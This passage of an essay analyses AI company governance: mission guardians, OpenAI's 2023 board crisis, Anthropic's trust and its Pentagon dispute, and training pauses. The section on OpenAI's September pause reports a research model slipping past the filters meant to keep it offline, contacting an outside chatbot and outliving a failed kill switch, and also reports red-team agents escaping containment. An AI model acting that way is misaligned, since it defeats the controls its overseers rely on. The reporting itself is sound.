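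Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs. They had a lot of money at stake, because OpenAI had been arranging for outside investors to buy their shares. During the crisis, some investors considered valuing their OpenAI holdings at zero. A share sale that went through in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. OpenAI also ran its models on Microsoft's computers and could hardly have operated without them. The board took Altman back after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

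The dismissal passes the test imperfectly, because ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they no longer trust. But directors elected by investors would probably have spoken to the largest investor first, and would have hesitated to act while the company's value was nearly tripling.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* blames the reversal on the staff and Microsoft, whom it calls superstakeholders. Employees paid only a salary usually want a stable employer, but those with valuable shares gain from risky growth, and skilled AI engineers have little fear of unemployment if the risk goes wrong. OpenAI had kept its investors away from the board but had given its staff and Microsoft a similar interest in profit and the ability to stop the company from working.

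The chapter states that its account of what the directors and staff were thinking is speculative. Some employees may have signed because they liked Altman, or because the board had explained so little. Still, a board making a costly decision has to consider who could quit over it.

The remedies the chapter discusses would be difficult to carry out. A developer could give staff more shares if it met safety goals over three years and fewer if it had accidents. A board that had drifted from the mission would be a bad choice to measure safety, so the chapter suggests an outside body such as Anthropic's trust. Three years may also be too short to reveal a mistake in research on a much more powerful system. Alternatively, a company could pay staff in cash and raise the money with debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, but few investors would lend enough on those terms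 to train a leading model.

### Ben & Jerry's and the case against guardians

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School draw almost the opposite lesson in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), arguing that mission guardians are dangerous because they can harm investors and defeat their own purpose. Gioino (2026) explains the argument and interviews Fried in *Harvard Law*.

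Their leading example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, Unilever accepted an independent board that chose its own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel. Unilever objected. Boycotts, lawsuits and pressure from activist investors followed, and seven American states sold pension-fund holdings worth almost $1 billion in total. Unilever's market value fell by $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months.

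In 2022 Unilever overrode the Ben & Jerry's board and gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later dismissed the brand's chief executive, one of the brand's founders resigned in protest, and Unilever's ice cream business became a separate company.

The decision easily passes the test. The guardians made it, it hurt the parent company, Unilever, and Unilever's objection shows what an ordinary owner would have done. But the fall in market value probably overstates the cost. Unilever warned in the same week that rising prices for materials would reduce its profits, and in January 2022 investors reacted badly to its attempt to buy the consumer health business of the drug company GSK. Both would have lowered the share price even without the ice cream dispute.

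Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company lost their seats, Altman kept his job, and several leading safety researchers left. Fried told Gioino that the attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it. Whether it did depends on what would have happened if the board had done nothing. Altman would still have been in charge, and the researchers might have stayed longer, but it is hard to know how much they could have changed.

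Fried thinks guardians have too much power over investors, while the *Amoral Drift* chapter argues that they have too little over staff and suppliers. Both can be right, as the OpenAI board's experience shows. The board could legally dismiss Altman without asking anyone, but in practice it could not make the dismissal last.

Fried considers Anthropic's version better because a large enough majority of stockholders can end the trust. He expects the trustees to back off if investors strongly dislike their plans. This may reassure investors, but it would trouble anyone who wants the trust to protect the public, because trustees who always back off will never force a costly decision. But Fried spoke in June 2026, before the founders had their special share. Since the listing, public investors apparently cannot remove the trust's powers unless the founders agree.

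### What defenders of guardians can reply

According to Gioino, only three companies have ever had guardians who could override investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Three cases are too few to support much of a general rule, but the count leaves out similar arrangements. Charitable foundations have long controlled large European companies such as Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg. Research summarised in the *Amoral Drift* chapter finds that such companies are fairly profitable and suggests that foundation control can help them resist short-term pressure.

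The research also suggests that foundations do better when their directors feel like owners, and that some separation between those directors and the company's managers helps keep the foundation independent. OpenAI's boards are nearly identical, so they provide little separation. Anthropic's trustees sit apart from the board, but according to the chapter, people with one-year terms are unlikely to come to feel like owners. A profitable brewer is only limited evidence about AI developers. It shows that a foundation need not ruin a company, but not that the foundation would give up a large profit to protect strangers.

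Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who study company law, make a more direct defence in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026). They argue that the form of control affects how boards frame a decision, even if no guardian intervenes. Anthropic's trust exists only to govern and takes no profit. The OpenAI Foundation can receive money from the company and has promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience. OpenAI's directors can therefore justify a lucrative contract as a way to pay for charity, which Anthropic's directors cannot do.

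### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Eldar and Ørberg offered this to explain the dispute in early 2026 over the limits Anthropic wanted on using Claude for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials argued that a private supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. This is a serious objection, because voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders.

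When Anthropic refused in late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The department also declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours.

Anthropic's contract had been worth up to $200 million, but the label put much more revenue at risk because defence contractors might also have had to drop Claude. The company told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it heard the case.

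The refusal did not cripple Anthropic. Its stock-market listing in November raised $81.3 billion, and the shares rose more than 34% on the first day, according to the Hindustan Times. The decision still counts as costly because that outcome was not obvious in February, when Anthropic accepted a risk whose size it could not know.

There is much less reason to credit the trust. Dario Amodei announced the refusal, and nothing public suggests that the trustees forced it. Anthropic did not announce until April that the trust's appointees were a majority of the board, and the founders did not yet have their 50.1% of the vote. In an abstract that LexBlog reproduced, Goldblatt attributes the difference between the two companies to "leadership conviction, not corporate form". OpenAI had the more elaborate structure and did not visibly resist.

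Eldar and Ørberg's explanation is possible, but Anthropic's directors had an excuse too, because a mission as broad as the "long term benefit of humanity" could cover helping a democracy defend itself. The more convincing defence of the structure is that it may keep leaders like Amodei in place. An ordinary board, elected by investors who had just seen the president ban their company's products, might have told its chief executive to sign. Anthropic's board did not, but it is unclear whether investors wanted it to.

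Companies without a mission guardian have both restricted military uses of their AI and loosened those restrictions. In 2018, protests by thousands of employees led Google to take the costly decision to let a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage lapse. Google also promised not to build AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025 without needing permission from anyone outside the company. In November 2024, Meta allowed American defence agencies to use its Llama models.

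Google's history suggests that employees who can defeat a guardian can sometimes do its job. It also suggests that a guardian might add a second party whose consent a company needs before it drops a promise. As far as the public knows, Anthropic's trust has not had to give or refuse that consent over military work.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026 a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the internet and used it to ask an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model kept running for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch*.

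OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, testing them and running them with tools. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* cites OpenAI as saying the pause lasted 11 days, so it must have begun about five days before the announcement.

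During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of the training environment. They escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting, so the pause improved its security as well as its image. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

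The cost of the pause is harder to judge. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but gives no figure. Instead of resuming training of the model that had escaped, OpenAI planned a new run, so it probably wasted some expensive computing. The pause was also short, at eleven days. An earlier one in August lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold even longer. OpenAI's new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

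Nobody has said publicly who ordered the September pause. OpenAI presented it as the company's decision. Altman had described the August pause the same way, saying OpenAI paused because its models were improving faster than its ability to make them safe (EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*). The Safety and Security Committee could have required either pause, but no public evidence shows that it did. Kolter's testimony about two requested delays came in May, before both pauses, so it can't show who ordered them.

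OpenAI also had several ordinary reasons to stop. Any company whose automatic shutdown had just failed would want to repair it, if only to protect its own systems. The Senate was investigating the Hugging Face attack, Florida was already in court, and another break-in during a known fault would have given every plaintiff better evidence. Two weeks earlier, Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that staff were resigning and former researchers' warnings were spreading widely. Siddiqui also reported that heavy use of Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan. If the company could move computers from training to serving paying customers, the pause would have cost it less than it seemed.

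### What rivals did

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026). This shows that a developer can stop without OpenAI's particular arrangement, but since Anthropic also has a mission guardian, we can't tell from its pause whether guardians matter.

Meta is a more useful comparison, because it had similar break-ins but has no body charged with protecting a mission. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted Meta's pace with OpenAI's slowdown in August. A defender of mission structures would predict this difference, but comparing only two companies leaves many other explanations. Meta may have been further behind, or its models may have frightened its researchers less. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta also gives him as much freedom from ordinary stockholders as Anthropic's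 founders have. A leader with that freedom can accept a loss for the sake of safety, or ignore investors who would prefer more caution.

Anthropic made a clearer choice on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei said the company would delay starting to train its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect it from theft. He said no particular security incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new leading model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

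This delay is better evidence of Anthropic's willingness to bear a cost than either company's response to an escape. Amodei had told new shareholders at the listing that Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure. Shareholders who dislike the delay cannot outvote the founders, so the founders' voting power may have mattered more than the trust, which has no reported role in the decision.

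A test that starts with costly decisions can also miss harmful ones that save money. The reported closure of OpenAI's Preparedness team may be an example, though *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists. If the report was right, an effective guardian should at least have questioned the closure. Someone judging a structure should therefore also ask which decisions its guardians allowed.

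### How directors use freedom to protect others

Evidence from larger groups of directors is helpful because a few famous cases may be unusual. More than 30 American states have passed constituency statutes, which let directors consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities when they decide whether to sell a company. In *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (2021), Lucian Bebchuk, Kobi Kastiel and Roberto Tallarita examined how directors used this freedom.

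Bebchuk and colleagues collected the terms of more than 100 sales to private equity firms over two decades, all of companies covered by these statutes, and compared what the directors obtained for each group. Private equity firms typically buy companies with a lot of borrowed money and try to raise their profits before selling them again. Employees and suppliers therefore had reason to worry, and the directors could ask for terms to protect them as part of the deal.

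Directors bargained successfully for shareholders, executives and themselves. They rarely obtained anything for employees, customers, suppliers or communities, and the few protections they did obtain mostly made little practical difference.

This is strong evidence that permission to protect people does not lead directors to do so. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, because constituency statutes only allow directors to consider other groups, whereas a public benefit corporation's directors must balance their interests. Shareholders also elected the directors in the study, who were selling the company and so would not have to face its staff afterwards. If it matters most who elects the board, a board elected by a foundation or trust could produce better results. If executives' and directors' own rewards matter more, the problem remains wherever they own shares or do business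 with the company.

Research on public benefit corporations has focused more on whether investors will accept the form than on what companies do afterwards. Michael Dorff, James Hicks and Steven Davidoff Solomon found in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021) that ordinary venture capital firms were willing to invest in these companies. The investors may accept lower returns for a good cause, or they may not expect the legal duty to cost them anything. Some scholars cited in the *Amoral Drift* chapter think the form is nearly redundant, because directors of ordinary companies already have wide freedom to consider groups other than shareholders.

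Listed public benefit corporations are still too few, and mostly too young, to show whether they keep their commitments for decades. The online marketplace Etsy gives some idea of the pressure they may face. When Etsy listed in 2015, it was an ordinary corporation with a certificate from B Lab for good social conduct. Two years later, under pressure from investors, it replaced its chief executive and cut a large part of its staff. B Lab's rules then required Etsy to become a benefit corporation to keep its certificate, and Etsy let the certificate lapse instead. A legal duty might have slowed these changes, but in most listed public benefit corporations, investors can still elect the board and, under Delaware's current rules, end the duty by a simple majority vote.

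### Rivals and governments

Even a perfect guardian controls only one company. Toner told WBOI in *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that the leading developers are "locked in a race" and that none has a settled scientific method for building these systems safely. If OpenAI stops and a rival does not, OpenAI bears the cost, while the public may face the same risk only slightly later. OpenAI's directors could then sincerely conclude that their mission requires them to continue.

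OpenAI complained in its November statement that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It has begun to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and wants the industry to use it in setting shared limits. Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with rivals, Siddiqui reported. But competition law makes such agreements risky. Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. A company can therefore fall behind rivals by pausing alone and be sued for trying to persuade them to join it.

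Governments can put more pressure on AI developers than competitors can. During the dispute with Anthropic, American officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private companies' production for national defence. A trust or nonprofit cannot overrule such an order, though it could make the company contest it in court. Goldblatt calls this kind of pressure "sovereign compulsion" and thinks no private company can resist it. In September, Trump also rejected a general slowdown, saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China.

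Goldblatt still thinks a structure can be useful if it makes a failure visible and expensive, giving outsiders a reason to respond. OpenAI's board did this in 2023 when it tried to dismiss Altman, which showed the public that the people responsible for the mission no longer trusted him.
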